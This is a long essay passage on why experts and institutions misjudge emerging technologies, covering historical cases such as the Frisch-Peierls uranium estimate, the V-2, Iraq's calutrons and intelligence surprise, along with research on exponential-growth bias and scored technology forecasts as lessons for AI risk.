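Rabi and Szilard went to ask Fermi why. He said there was a remote possibility that fission emitted neutrons and that a chain reaction could follow. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent was "not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it". He said he would get excited if a doctor gave him those odds of dying from pneumonia.

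As Szilard tells it, Rabi accepted Fermi's number but objected to his calling it "remote". Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing the possibility down, while he took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions. It would have helped if someone had asked Hillenkoetter what number he had in mind in 1948, when he told Truman that a Soviet bomb by mid-1950 was "remotely possible".

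Settling the question also took little money or time. Szilard borrowed $2,000 to rent a gram of radium, and on 3 March 1939 he and Walter Zinn saw the neutrons in one afternoon. Fermi soon saw them too.

People who warn about AI now tell this story as a lesson. One version, *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, appears on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book arguing that advanced AI could kill everyone. The article sensibly rejects the moral that every remote possibility deserves worry, and concludes that a renowned expert's first intuition is a poor guide to drastic change.

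But their version has Szilard going to Rabi and Fermi straight after his idea of 1933, which leaves out five years and the discovery of fission. In 1933 "Nuts!" would have been a defensible reply, because Szilard had not found an element that worked. By the time of the real conversation, Fermi had himself raised the possibility of a chain reaction at a meeting in Washington, so he was probably objecting more to the secrecy than to the physics. The Columbia group published its results in April 1939, after a French group had published first, although on the same page Fermi loses the argument over publication.

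### How much uranium does a bomb need?

A lump of uranium loses neutrons through its surface. As the lump grows, its volume increases faster than its surface, so it loses a smaller share of its neutrons. The critical mass is the amount at which fission produces just enough neutrons to replace those lost.

Most early estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need assumed natural uranium and were in tonnes. In May 1939 Francis Perrin in Paris calculated about 40 tonnes of uranium oxide, or about 12 if surrounded by iron to reflect neutrons. Szilard wrote that spring that a bomb would probably be too heavy for an aircraft. The letter he drafted for Einstein to send to President Roosevelt in August described a bomb that a boat would carry into a port.

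Natural uranium is 99.3 per cent uranium-238 and only 0.7 per cent uranium-235. The physicists soon learned that slow neutrons split uranium-235, while uranium-238 mostly absorbs neutrons, so even 40 tonnes would not have exploded. Frisch and Peierls (1940) explained in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* that collisions in ordinary uranium slow the neutrons to energies at which uranium-238 absorbs too many of them, however large the block. Mixing in water slows them further, but the reaction is then so slow that the uranium flies apart after releasing about as much energy as ordinary explosive.

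The obvious alternative was pure uranium-235. In April 1939 Bohr told the American Physical Society that a chain reaction in it could wreck the area for miles around a laboratory. Wendell Furry of Harvard spoke of a ball a yard across, which would weigh more than seven tonnes. But uranium-235 and uranium-238 are chemically identical and differ in mass by about one per cent, so they are very hard to separate. That month Bohr told colleagues at Princeton that separating enough was out of the question: "It would take the entire efforts of a country to make a bomb."

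Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee at the University of Birmingham, published a general formula for the critical mass in 1939. He had hesitated for fear of drawing attention to the subject, but went ahead because a chain reaction in natural uranium looked impossible and separating useful amounts of uranium-235 improbable. He put no numbers into the formula. Frisch had also come to Birmingham, and around February 1940 he asked Peierls what would happen if someone had a large sample of pure uranium-235.

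They needed to know how far a neutron travels before it splits a nucleus. This depends on how tightly the nuclei are packed and on the fission cross-section, which measures how large a target each nucleus presents. Frisch and Peierls assumed a cross-section of 10 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres) and a density of 15 grams per cubic centimetre, which means about 3.8 × 10²² nuclei in each cubic centimetre. The distance is then

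1 ÷ (3.8 × 10²² × 10⁻²³) ≈ 2.6 cm.

With 2.3 neutrons from each fission, Peierls's formula gave a critical radius of 0.8 times this distance, or 2.1 cm. A sphere of that size weighs about 600 grams, and they suggested about one kilogram for a bomb. They estimated that 100,000 separating tubes could produce 100 grams of nearly pure uranium-235 a day, enough for a bomb every ten days.

The modern critical mass is about 46 kg, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, so Frisch and Peierls's estimate was too low by a factor of about 75. Pearson (2024), in *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass*, traces the error to the conjectured value of 10 barns. *Frisch's likely path to the 2.1 cm critical radius* (2026) adds that they mistakenly ignored scattering, in which a neutron bounces off a nucleus without splitting it.

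| Quantity | Frisch and Peierls, 1940 | Modern value |
|---|---|---|
| Fission cross-section for fast neutrons | 10 barns | About 1.2 barns |
| Scattering | Ignored | More frequent than fission |
| Density of the metal | 15 g/cm³ | About 19 g/cm³ |
| Critical radius | 2.1 cm | About 8.4 cm |
| Critical mass | 0.6 kg | About 46 kg |

The mistakes partly cancelled. They used a cross-section that was too large, which made their estimate of the metal needed too low, but they also left out scattering, which made it too high, because scattering keeps neutrons inside the metal for longer. With the modern cross-section and no scattering, their formula gives roughly 300 kg. At 100 grams a day, making enough for one bomb would have taken about eight years, and the British government might well have lost interest.

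*Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) judges the analysis "fundamentally sound" despite its low estimate of the critical mass. That is fair, because an aircraft can carry the actual critical mass of 46 kg, and the Hiroshima bomb held about 64 kg of enriched uranium. The separation method Frisch and Peierls proposed failed with the uranium gas they had in mind, but other methods worked.

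Physicists had missed the answer because they assumed a bomb would have to use natural uranium, thinking that nobody could separate enough uranium-235. But nobody had worked out how much uranium-235 a bomb needed. Separating tonnes of it would have been hopeless, but if kilograms were enough, the process would only be expensive.

The Germans knew the same physics. *Predictions of critical radii for reactors and bombs 1939–45* (2025) finds that Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in the German uranium project, concentrated on reactors and apparently did not make a bomb calculation until August 1945, when he was a prisoner in England.

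### The V-2 and solid fuel

Frederick Lindemann, Churchill's friend and scientific adviser, was among those who doubted the uranium bomb in 1939. In 1943, by then Lord Cherwell, he also doubted that Germany had a long-range rocket.

The evidence for a German rocket was fairly good. Agents had reported it, British eavesdroppers had overheard two captured German generals discussing it, and in June 1943 aerial photographs showed rocket-like objects at Peenemünde on the Baltic coast. British rocket experts estimated that such a weapon would weigh 60 tons or more. Cherwell thought a rocket of that size impractical and suggested that the objects were dummies meant to distract from a pilotless aircraft.

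British military rockets burned cordite, a solid fuel. Ignoring gravity and air resistance, a rocket's top speed is its exhaust speed multiplied by the natural logarithm of the ratio of its fuelled mass to its empty mass. To reach London from the Dutch coast, a rocket needs a speed of about 1.6 km per second. Solid fuel burns inside its own case, so the whole case has to withstand the pressure, and British rockets carried more metal than fuel.

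Suppose a rocket's case weighs only as much as its fuel, and the exhaust leaves at 2 km per second. The mass ratio is then 2, and its natural logarithm is 0.69. Multiplying that by the exhaust speed gives the rocket's final speed, about 1.4 km per second before any losses. Making the rocket bigger does not raise this speed if the case grows in proportion to the fuel.

In a liquid-fuelled rocket, pumps feed the fuel into a small combustion chamber, so only the chamber has to be strong and the tanks can be thin. The V-2, which burned alcohol with liquid oxygen, weighed about 13 tonnes fuelled and about 4 empty. That ratio gives a speed of about 2.3 km per second, which leaves enough for the rocket's range after losses to gravity and drag.

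Isaac Lubbock, a Shell engineer, had been testing a motor in England that burned petrol with liquid oxygen, and in the autumn of 1943 he explained to the British investigators what liquid fuel could do. This removed the technical basis for Cherwell's objection, but Cherwell still doubted the rocket and predicted that it would prove to be a mare's nest. The first V-2 hit London on 8 September 1944. Liquid fuel was not a secret, since the American Robert Goddard had launched a liquid-fuelled rocket in 1926 and amateurs in Berlin had flown several in the early 1930s.

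Cherwell's doubts did less harm than they might have, because Churchill had Peenemünde bombed in August 1943 anyway. Cherwell was also right to expect a pilotless aircraft, as the V-1 reached London three months before the V-2.

### Iraq's calutrons

Before the Gulf War of 1991, foreign governments judged Iraq's progress towards a nuclear bomb largely by its reactors and its attempts to buy parts for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines most countries then preferred for new enrichment plants. They missed a large programme that used an enrichment method from the 1940s.

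A calutron sends a beam of charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the lighter uranium-235 atoms into a slightly tighter curve than the heavier ones. When the curve has a radius of 1.2 metres, the two kinds land about 1.5 cm apart, and a collector catches each separately. The method wastes most of the uranium and uses enormous amounts of electricity. The United States used calutrons to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, then shut nearly all of them down because another process was far cheaper. It later released much of the technical information about them.

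Iraqi engineers worked from that published material. They could make many of the parts at home or order them abroad without attracting the attention that centrifuge parts did. After the war, a defector helped point United Nations inspectors to the equipment. In June 1991, Iraqi soldiers fired over the inspectors' heads while the inspectors photographed lorries hauling away the huge magnet parts. Iraq admitted the programme in July.

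Calutrons were obsolete for a superpower that wanted hundreds of bombs at the lowest cost. Iraq wanted a few bombs and a method that others would overlook, and it had oil money to pay for the inefficiency. The analysts were mirror-imaging, assuming that Iraq would choose as their own governments had. They were more wrong about the method than about the date. Iraq's calutrons had produced less than a kilogram of slightly enriched uranium, and experts still disagree about how close Iraq was to a bomb.

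### Clarke's two failures

In all these cases, the experts judged a goal by the one route they had in mind: particle accelerators, natural uranium, solid fuel or centrifuges. They were largely right about the first three, but they went wrong in assuming that their judgment of the route also applied to the goal.

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke collected errors of this sort in *Profiles of the Future* (1962) and sorted them into two groups. In a "failure of nerve", the expert has all the relevant facts but will not accept what they imply. Clarke's examples include the American astronomer Simon Newcomb, who argued shortly before the Wright brothers flew that known materials and machinery could not produce a practical flying machine. In a "failure of imagination", the expert reasons correctly from the known facts but does not allow for an important one that nobody has discovered.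 Clarke's examples include Rutherford and the philosopher Auguste Comte, who declared in 1835 that nobody would ever learn what stars are made of.

Cherwell's doubts are a failure of nerve. So is the neglect of pure uranium-235, although Bohr and Peierls were not timid. They did not do the calculation because they thought the answer could not matter. The Iraqi case fits neither group well, because the analysts' governments understood calutrons well but had stopped thinking about them.

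The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A failure of nerve can end when someone finishes the calculation, as Frisch and Peierls did within weeks. But no calculation in 1933 would have revealed fission, so the most Rutherford could do was limit his claim to present means and present knowledge, as he did.

### Doubts that proved right

Clarke also proposed a law that when a distinguished but elderly scientist calls something impossible, he is very probably wrong. But he drew it from a collection of mistakes, and people rarely retell stories about doubters who were right.

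Rutherford was right to doubt that accelerators could be a practical source of power. Ernest Lawrence, who invented the cyclotron, replied in 1933 that the problem was "purely a matter of marksmanship" and that his laboratory would keep trying to hit more nuclei. Accelerators have improved enormously since then, but nobody has built a power station that works by firing protons at a target.

Rutherford was also right to reject a scheme that Szilard brought to him in Cambridge. Szilard proposed that alpha particles (helium nuclei) would knock protons out of light elements, and that the protons would split lithium and release more alpha particles. Rutherford knew that each step rarely happened. If each succeeds once in a million attempts, the pair succeeds once in a trillion. Szilard told a friend that he "was thrown out of Rutherford's office". Szilard was wrong about this chain reaction but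 right about the neutron version, so nobody could have used his reputation to decide which to fund.

Weapons give similar examples. In *Technological Optimism and the Imagined Future*, Regens, Uttley and Vandepeer review wars since 1914 and conclude that new technology usually disrupts an enemy for a while but seldom transforms war. They note that in 1925 the strategist Basil Liddell Hart correctly saw the importance of aircraft, tanks and submarines but overestimated poison gas. Their survey is short and does not count cases, so it cannot show how often enthusiasts are wrong.

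The doubters' record on atomic energy also depends on when one checks it. In 1903 newspapers were already claiming that an ounce of radium could drive a car around the world. Fermi's team started the first reactor in December 1942, so someone who said every year from 1903 that useful atomic power was more than ten years away would have been right until late 1932. Rutherford gave his speech nine years and three months before the reactor started. Doubters had been right for three decades, and nothing in that record showed that it was about to end. To learn how often experts' doubts are right, one needs forecasts written down in advance and scored when they fell due.

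## Why do institutions fail to act on signs they already hold?

The British government set up a committee of scientists, code-named MAUD, to check Frisch and Peierls's calculation. In July 1941 the committee concluded that a bomb containing about 25 pounds of uranium-235 was feasible. Its findings went to Lyman Briggs, who chaired the American government's uranium committee. When the Birmingham physicist Mark Oliphant visited Washington in late August and asked why nobody had replied, he learned that Briggs had put the papers in his safe without showing them to his committee.

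The experts had got the answer roughly right and sent it to the proper official. Scholars of intelligence have studied failures like this since the 1960s, mostly in surprise attacks, and disagree about what causes them and how much anyone can do to prevent them.

### Too much evidence, or too little

Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian who worked with the RAND Corporation, gave the first influential explanation in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). In 1941 American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages. On 24 September Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into five areas and report which warships lay in each. The purpose seems obvious in hindsight, but Japanese consulates were also reporting on ships at other American ports, and most of the evidence pointed to an attack in Southeast Asia, which Japan also carried out. Naval intelligence officers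 took the Honolulu message as another example of Japanese thoroughness.

Wohlstetter blamed "a plethora of irrelevant" material for the failure to anticipate the attack on Pearl Harbor. Each true signal arrived among many others that fitted a different explanation just as well, and nothing showed that it was the important one. Radar operators on Oahu detected and reported a large group of aircraft nearly an hour before the bombing began. The duty officer assumed that they were American bombers flying in from California, some of which were due.

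The historian David Kahn objected in 1991 that the Americans had too little evidence, since no message they had read mentioned an attack on Pearl Harbor. If he is right, the remedy was more spies and reconnaissance flights, though if Wohlstetter is right, these would have brought in more noise as well. The Soviet biological weapons programme fits Kahn's view, since the West could not see inside the buildings. Neither view explains the Bitterfeld calcium, which the CIA's analysts picked out of the noise, correctly interpreted as a sign of reactors, and then rejected.

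### Fitting new facts to old beliefs

The political scientist Robert Jervis explained that kind of rejection in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), arguing that people interpret new information to fit what they already believe. He thought this could be reasonable, since a physicist who dropped a good theory after every odd reading would get nowhere. The danger is that people don't notice how much a belief shapes their interpretation, and they count evidence as support for it when the same evidence would fit a rival belief equally well.

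Jervis also thought that people can explain away contrary facts that arrive one at a time, when the same facts together might have changed their minds. This makes progress in a technology easy to dismiss, because it usually comes as a series of modest results, and people can find a reason to discount each one.

The Hamas raid of October 2023 is a recent example. According to Wirtz, Israeli intelligence reportedly had a copy of the attack plan, code-named "Jericho Wall", at least a year beforehand. In July 2023 an analyst reported that Hamas's exercises matched part of the plan, and soldiers monitoring the border kept reporting rehearsals for breaching it. Senior officers did not dispute any of this, but they pictured Hamas having to fight its way through an alert Israeli army. Days before the raid, Israeli intelligence judged that Hamas could breach the barrier at only a few points, but it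 breached about thirty. The officers were right that Hamas could not defeat an alert army, but this did not rule out a successful surprise attack.

Mirror-imaging works in a similar way. In September 1962 the CIA predicted that the Soviet Union would not put nuclear missiles in Cuba because it would be too risky. Wirtz points out in *Theory of Surprise* that Khrushchev's advisers warned him of the same risk. The analysts had judged the risk correctly but still got the forecast wrong. Wirtz concludes that analysts often have to persuade their superiors that an opponent is about to do something that looks like, and sometimes is, a mistake.

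The same habit of mind produces false alarms. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most of them thought it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Inspectors found no such stockpiles after the invasion. The analysts remembered missing the calutrons before 1991 and expected Iraq to hide things, so they read a lack of evidence as a sign of good concealment. In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), Jervis argued that the most plausible reading of the evidence had been that Iraq had the weapons, but that the analysts should have been much less certain.

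### Lanir's fundamental surprise

Zvi Lanir, an Israeli strategist who studied the 1973 war, thought that the worst surprises overturn a whole picture of the world. *This Is an Every-Service Problem* (Cline, 2026) retells the anecdote Lanir used to explain this. Noah Webster, the dictionary-maker, comes home early and finds his wife with another man. "You surprised me," she says, and he replies that she has astonished him. The wife's surprise was situational, because knowing when her husband would return would have prevented it. Webster's was fundamental, because he had been wrong about his marriage, and knowing when anyone would arrive would not have helped him.

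Lanir's paradox is that an organisation may become more exposed to fundamental surprise as it gets better at preventing situational surprise. Such an organisation divides the work among specialists and tunes its sensors to known dangers, so its staff have few ways to notice that the list of dangers is out of date. Cline, a US Army major who works on space operations, gives the example of Shijian-21, a Chinese satellite with a robotic arm for removing debris. American trackers can follow its every move, but the arm can also grip a working satellite, so they can no longer assume that weapons in orbit look different from other equipment.

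Sputnik fits this idea well. The CIA had forecast the year of the launch, but the Eisenhower administration misjudged what a satellite would mean to the public. The concept is easier to apply after a surprise than before one, though. Almost any bad surprise can be called fundamental once someone has found the mistaken assumption, and if an army major can describe an assumption in print, at least some people have already questioned it. Cline acknowledges that searching for changed meanings can lead to vagueness and paralysis, and she would keep ordinary early warning alongside it.

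### Warnings that arrive and are not acted on

Richard Betts, another political scientist, argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that leaders who receive intelligence analysis made most of the worst mistakes in the famous cases. Analysts made some, and the people who collect intelligence seldom did. In *Surprise Despite Warning* (1980) he added that victims of sudden attack had usually received warnings but failed to use the time this gave them. The evidence was ambiguous, a response cost money and might provoke the enemy, and leaders waited to be sure. Stalin had many warnings of the German invasion in 1941, but he held his forces back partly for fear of giving Hitler a pretext.

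Betts argues that intelligence failures are inevitable because each remedy creates a new problem. An agency that always assumes the worst raises so many alarms that leaders ignore it. A devil's advocate, appointed to argue against the prevailing view, loses influence once everyone knows that disagreeing is part of the job. Merging rival agencies reduces confusion but also removes dissent. Betts thought that reforms could help a little and that governments should also prepare to be surprised.

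Institutions often fail to act on a correct warning because earlier warnings seemed false. Between November 1939 and May 1940, Hitler postponed his attack in the west some 29 times. Hans Oster, an officer in German military intelligence, secretly passed several of the dates to the Dutch military attaché in Berlin, Gijsbertus Sas. Because of the postponements, a date that was correct when Oster sent it could look false a week later. By the time Sas reported the actual date, many of his superiors no longer trusted him.

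Kam and others call this the cry-wolf syndrome, but it doesn't always happen. The US Air Force's system for detecting nuclear tests had given 111 alerts with natural causes before the one in September 1949, which its operators still took seriously. Checking an alert took a few flights and some laboratory work, whereas acting on Sas's warnings meant putting an army on alert. People probably tire of making demanding responses sooner than they tire of hearing alarms.

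Secrecy can stop a warning before it reaches anyone who would recognise it. The American commanders in Hawaii never saw the message about the five areas, because Washington restricted the decoded traffic to protect the source. In early 2000 the CIA learned that two al-Qaeda members had visas for the United States or had travelled there, but did not put them on a watch list until late August 2001, less than three weeks before they helped hijack an airliner. Briggs did the same on a smaller scale with his safe. In each case the secrecy had a sensible purpose, and the people enforcing it could not know who else needed the information.

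Even when specialists and ministers talk, they can mean different things by the same words. In 1951 an American estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". A State Department official asked Sherman Kent, later the head of the CIA's estimates office, what odds that meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour, far higher than the official had supposed. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

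Specialists sometimes admit that their warnings are not getting through. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a paper from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) argue that current American defence plans cannot by themselves keep the country safe from threats that use AI. They concede that they and their colleagues have "so far not been effective in warning" of this. They also want the government to build a large AI computing centre for the weapons laboratories, so a minister might reasonably discount some of their warning.

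### Can better warning prevent surprise?

Erik Dahl, a former US Navy intelligence officer, disputes Betts's pessimism. In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) he compared famous failures with attacks that intelligence had helped to defeat, including terrorist plots. Broad warnings were common in both groups and seldom changed what anyone did. In the successful cases, leaders received precise warning of a particular attack and were willing to listen.

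He mainly compares Pearl Harbor with Midway, six months later. In spring 1942 American codebreakers in Hawaii suspected that "AF" in Japanese messages stood for Midway Island. They had Midway's garrison broadcast a false report that its water plant had failed, and the Japanese soon reported in a message that AF was short of water. Admiral Chester Nimitz trusted his codebreakers over doubters in Washington and put three aircraft carriers in position. His intelligence officer's forecast of where and when the Japanese would appear was off by about five miles and five minutes.

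Wirtz suggests that the difference also arose because a carrier attack in those waters was no longer a new idea after Pearl Harbor, which makes it harder to credit the better intelligence alone. Betts argued only that no reform could make warnings succeed every time, and Dahl's cases do not refute this.

A terrorist plot has a date, a target and people to arrest, but a forecast that a rival may have a new kind of weapon within five years is the kind of broad warning that Dahl found leaders ignoring. Demonstrations can supply some of the missing precision. Szilard and Fermi argued about neutrons for weeks before an afternoon's experiment settled the matter. But a convincing demonstration usually becomes possible only when the technology is close, which leaves little time to prepare.

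### When the budget is slower than the threat

A quantity that doubles every D months grows by a factor of 2^(T/D) over T months. Over a 24-month budget cycle, a quantity that doubles every four months grows 64-fold, and one that doubles every seven months grows about 11-fold. Published estimates of the doubling times of some AI abilities include figures close to both four and seven months.

Suppose a planner sees a quantity double from 50 to 100 in four months and expects it to grow by another 50 every four months. The planner would forecast 400 after two years, but if the doubling continued, the quantity would reach 6,400.

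The last column of the table shows what share of the dangerous level the threat has reached by the time work must begin on a defence that takes two years to fund and build.

| Doubling time | Growth over 24 months | Growth the straight-line planner expects | Level at which a two-year defence must start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 64 times | 4 times | 1.6% of the dangerous level |
| 7 months | 11 times | 2.7 times | 9% of the dangerous level |

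An official who hears that a threat has reached 1.6 per cent of the level that matters will sensibly ask why it is urgent. The growth may not last two years, and a quantity such as the length of the tasks a system can complete may grow 64-fold while the danger grows far less. A planner who trusted every doubling curve would buy many defences against threats that levelled off.

Many defence projects last much longer than a budget cycle. Generous and colleagues note that construction of the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and that the class is due to serve until late in the century. They say defence planning relies on two clocks, one for a country's own weapons projects and one for science in general, and they expect AI to put the clocks out of step.

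Their main example is protein folding, or working out a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. Between 1994 and 2016, accuracy on the hardest proteins rose from about 14 to 32 per cent. They estimate that at that rate it would have taken until the 2070s to match the accuracy of AlphaFold, an AI program from Google DeepMind that solved much of the problem by 2020. No doubling formula would have predicted the jump, because it came from a new method.

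Another cited example is AI's identification of nearly 400,000 new inorganic compounds, which would have taken more than a century at the old pace of about 2,500 a year. This example is weaker, since the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri found little evidence in 2024 that the compounds were both new and useful.

### How people misjudge growth

People often underestimate exponential growth, as a straight-line planner would. In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a made-up pollution index for five successive years (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148) and asked them to estimate the index five years later. Each figure is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is roughly 22,000. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90 per cent of the participants gave less than half the correct answer and two-thirds gave less than a tenth.

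The first of those results can come from a small error, because errors compound. Someone who multiplied by 2.35 each year instead of 2.7 would finish below half the correct figure. To finish below a tenth of it, a person must multiply by about 1.7 or less, which is a serious error. Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, goes further, calling the study "seriously flawed" and faulting later researchers for citing it for decades without checking it. The general finding does not depend on this study, since later experiments with other designs also support it.

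*Intuition and exponential growth* asked people to estimate how many cases an infectious disease would reach in 30 days, starting from 974. Some participants learned that cases were growing by 26 per cent a day, and others that they were doubling every three days, which is almost exactly the same rate. The correct answer is about a million cases.

In the first group, 90 per cent showed the bias and the median guess was 15,000. In the second, 67 per cent did, and the median was 256,000. Both groups did even worse when estimating how many cases slower growth would prevent. The correct answer was again close to a million, but the median guesses were 8,600 and 82,000. If ministers reason like this, they will undervalue early action even more than they underestimate the threat.

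People can also underestimate exponential growth that has already happened. In the first study of *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants estimated the number of coronavirus cases on each of the five days up to 21 March 2020. They overestimated the first three days and underestimated the last two, and on average they underestimated the growth by 45.7 per cent. The paper also found that correcting this misperception increased support for social distancing.

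More data does not seem to correct people's underestimates of exponential growth. That is the main result of *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, which also describes people as applying a constant growth factor that is too small. Changing the presentation helps more. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar found much smaller errors when people saw a falling quantity, such as land per person, instead of a rising one, such as people per square kilometre. Briefing officials in doubling times is another easy improvement, though two-thirds of the people given the doubling time still guessed too low.

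These estimates of exponential growth were mostly quick guesses by members of the public or students, whereas defence ministries can use spreadsheets. But according to *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, a calculator corrects only arithmetic mistakes, not conceptual ones. Participants in that study were also far too confident in their answers. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* notes that even people with advanced mathematical training underestimate exponential growth. This bias probably explains more about the people who see a growth curve for a minute in a briefing than about the analysts who draw it.

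### "No fire alarm"

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which now works on the risks of advanced AI. He thinks institutions would wait too long even if they understood growth. His 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, about AI that can do most of what human minds can, starts with an experiment that Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They let smoke into a waiting room through a vent. Of the students who were alone there, 75 per cent reported it. Only 10 per cent reported it when they were with two people who were secretly working for the experimenters and ignored the smoke.

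Yudkowsky concludes from this that people look to one another to decide whether something is an emergency, and that nobody wants to look foolish. He argues that a fire alarm is often weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but it lets everyone know that everyone else has heard it, so leaving the building is no longer embarrassing. He thinks general AI will have no equivalent. There will be warning signs, but experts will always be able to dispute them, because each advance looks less impressive once somebody has explained it. An institution that waits for an agreed sign will therefore wait until it is too late.

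Yudkowsky supports this with a question he put to a conference panel in 2017. Some researchers had said that general AI was far off, and he asked them to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident AI would not manage within two years. One answered that no program would score 80 to 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to. The best scores then were around 50 to 60 per cent. The forecast held for the two years, but within another year programs were scoring about 90 per cent. Yudkowsky's point was that researchers who had spoken confidently about decades hesitated to make predictions about the next two years.

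Katja Grace of AI Impacts, an AI forecasting research group, replied in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021). She doubts that fire alarms work mainly by sparing people embarrassment, and she observes that societies act on many risks that never had a single agreed alarm. Later events partly support her, because taking the risk from AI seriously in public became respectable without any agreed sign that general AI was near. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and hundreds of researchers signed a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI deserved the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. That November, 28 countries signed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park.

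Yudkowsky's narrower claim, that there will be no agreed sign that general AI is near, has held up better, as experts still disagree about how near it is. But we would also expect no agreed sign if a technology were fifty years away or never coming, and he doesn't claim that the lack of one proves general AI is close. His argument shows that waiting for agreement is a bad rule, but not how much to spend in the meantime.

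### Hindsight

Everyone who tells these stories knows how they ended. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested how such knowledge affects judgement. Participants read a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, then estimated the chances of four outcomes. Those who were not told the result gave a British victory about 34 per cent on average, while those told that the British had won gave it about 57 per cent. Those told instead that the Gurkhas had won gave that outcome about 38 per cent, compared with about 21 per cent among those told nothing. In further experiments, people asked to answer as if they did not know the result were unable to do so. Knowing the result also changed which facts in the account people considered important.

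In a related study that year, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth had students estimate the chances of possible events before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union. When the students later tried to recall their estimates, most overstated the chances they had given to events they believed had happened.

Hindsight affects nearly all the evidence for theories of warning failure. A historian of Pearl Harbor already knows which of thousands of messages to look for. Wirtz observes that after a surprise, investigators can generally find accurate evidence, or even an eerily prophetic analysis, somewhere in the files. Agencies that employ many analysts will usually have one who was right, so finding that person shows very little about whether anyone could have recognised the warning at the time. To judge that, one would also need to examine the confident warnings in the same files that proved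 wrong. Hindsight may also have shaped Eloise Page's memory of knowing Sputnik's launch date by May 1957.

Successful warnings are also easy to miss, because a government that acts on a warning may prevent the event that would have proved it right. Critics can then call the warning a false alarm. Studies that look only at disasters therefore make institutions look worse than they are, so Dahl's inclusion of foiled attacks is an advantage over most earlier work.

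Fischhoff found in later experiments that telling people about hindsight bias does little to reduce it. In a 1977 study, Paul Slovic and Fischhoff found that it helped to ask people to explain how the opposite result might have come about. Readers can try the same exercise before judging the CIA's uranium analysts. If the first Soviet test had come in mid-1953, historians would have explained that the Bitterfeld calcium went to reactors that stood idle for lack of ore, and would have praised the analysts for trusting the geology.

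## How accurate are forecasts of technology, AI included?

A few researchers have scored old written forecasts, which hindsight cannot alter. Three such studies cover technology. The success rates they report for long-range forecasts range from 14 to 76 per cent, largely because the researchers treated dates differently.

### What authors in the 1990s expected of war in 2020

In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), Kott and Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory scored 1990s forecasts of what armies would have by 2020. They took 81 statements from a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon, papers from an Army planning project, and a thriller by an Army intelligence officer, Ralph Peters. One statement was that swarms of armed drones would be able to destroy many ground targets.

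Ten senior Army scientists scored the statements independently, using only public information. A statement counted as true if, by 2020, someone in any technologically developed country had built and tested a working system, was selling one, or had put one into use, even experimentally. Scorers could give partial credit, but 71 of the 81 statements ended up with a 0 or 1. The average score was 0.76.

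The forecasters did best on sensors (0.95) and on cyber and electronic warfare (0.94), and worst on weapons that fire at a visible target (0.50). Forecasts about gathering and handling information averaged 0.87, and those about physical effects 0.65. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, reports a similar split among 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener forecast in 1967. A panel judged fewer than half of the 100 forecasts good and timely, but about 80 per cent of those on computers and communication. Albright attributes the difference to computing already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, which gave forecasters a trend to extend.

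Some of the military forecasts were easy to get right. One, from 1996, was that a cruise missile would be stealthy, and the US Air Force already had a stealthy one by then. Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' hedges, turning "possible if research goes well" into an unqualified prediction. The low average for visible-target weapons is partly due to who happened to be in the sample. Peters expected an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, while O'Hanlon expected none on any aircraft or ground vehicle. Forecasters also contradicted each other about laser weapons, so at least one had to be wrong each time.

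A bigger problem for anyone worried about surprise is that Kott and Perconti did not look for technologies that arrived by 2020 without appearing in any of the forecasts they studied. They call this a profound limitation. A planner whose forecasts were 76 per cent accurate could still lose a war to a technology that none of them mentioned.

### Getting the date right

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) used a much stricter rule in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. They evaluated about 300 forecasts for the Pentagon's research office, each naming the year an event would happen. A forecast succeeded only if it was off by no more than 30 per cent of the time between when it was made and the year it named. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003.

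By this rule, 38 or 39 per cent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, and only 14 per cent of the longer ones. The rule explains much of the difference between these results and Kott and Perconti's. If someone predicted in 1996 that a weapon would exist by 2020 and it appeared in 2010, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as a success, and Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure. Such an early arrival can be worse for a defence ministry than if the weapon had never appeared.

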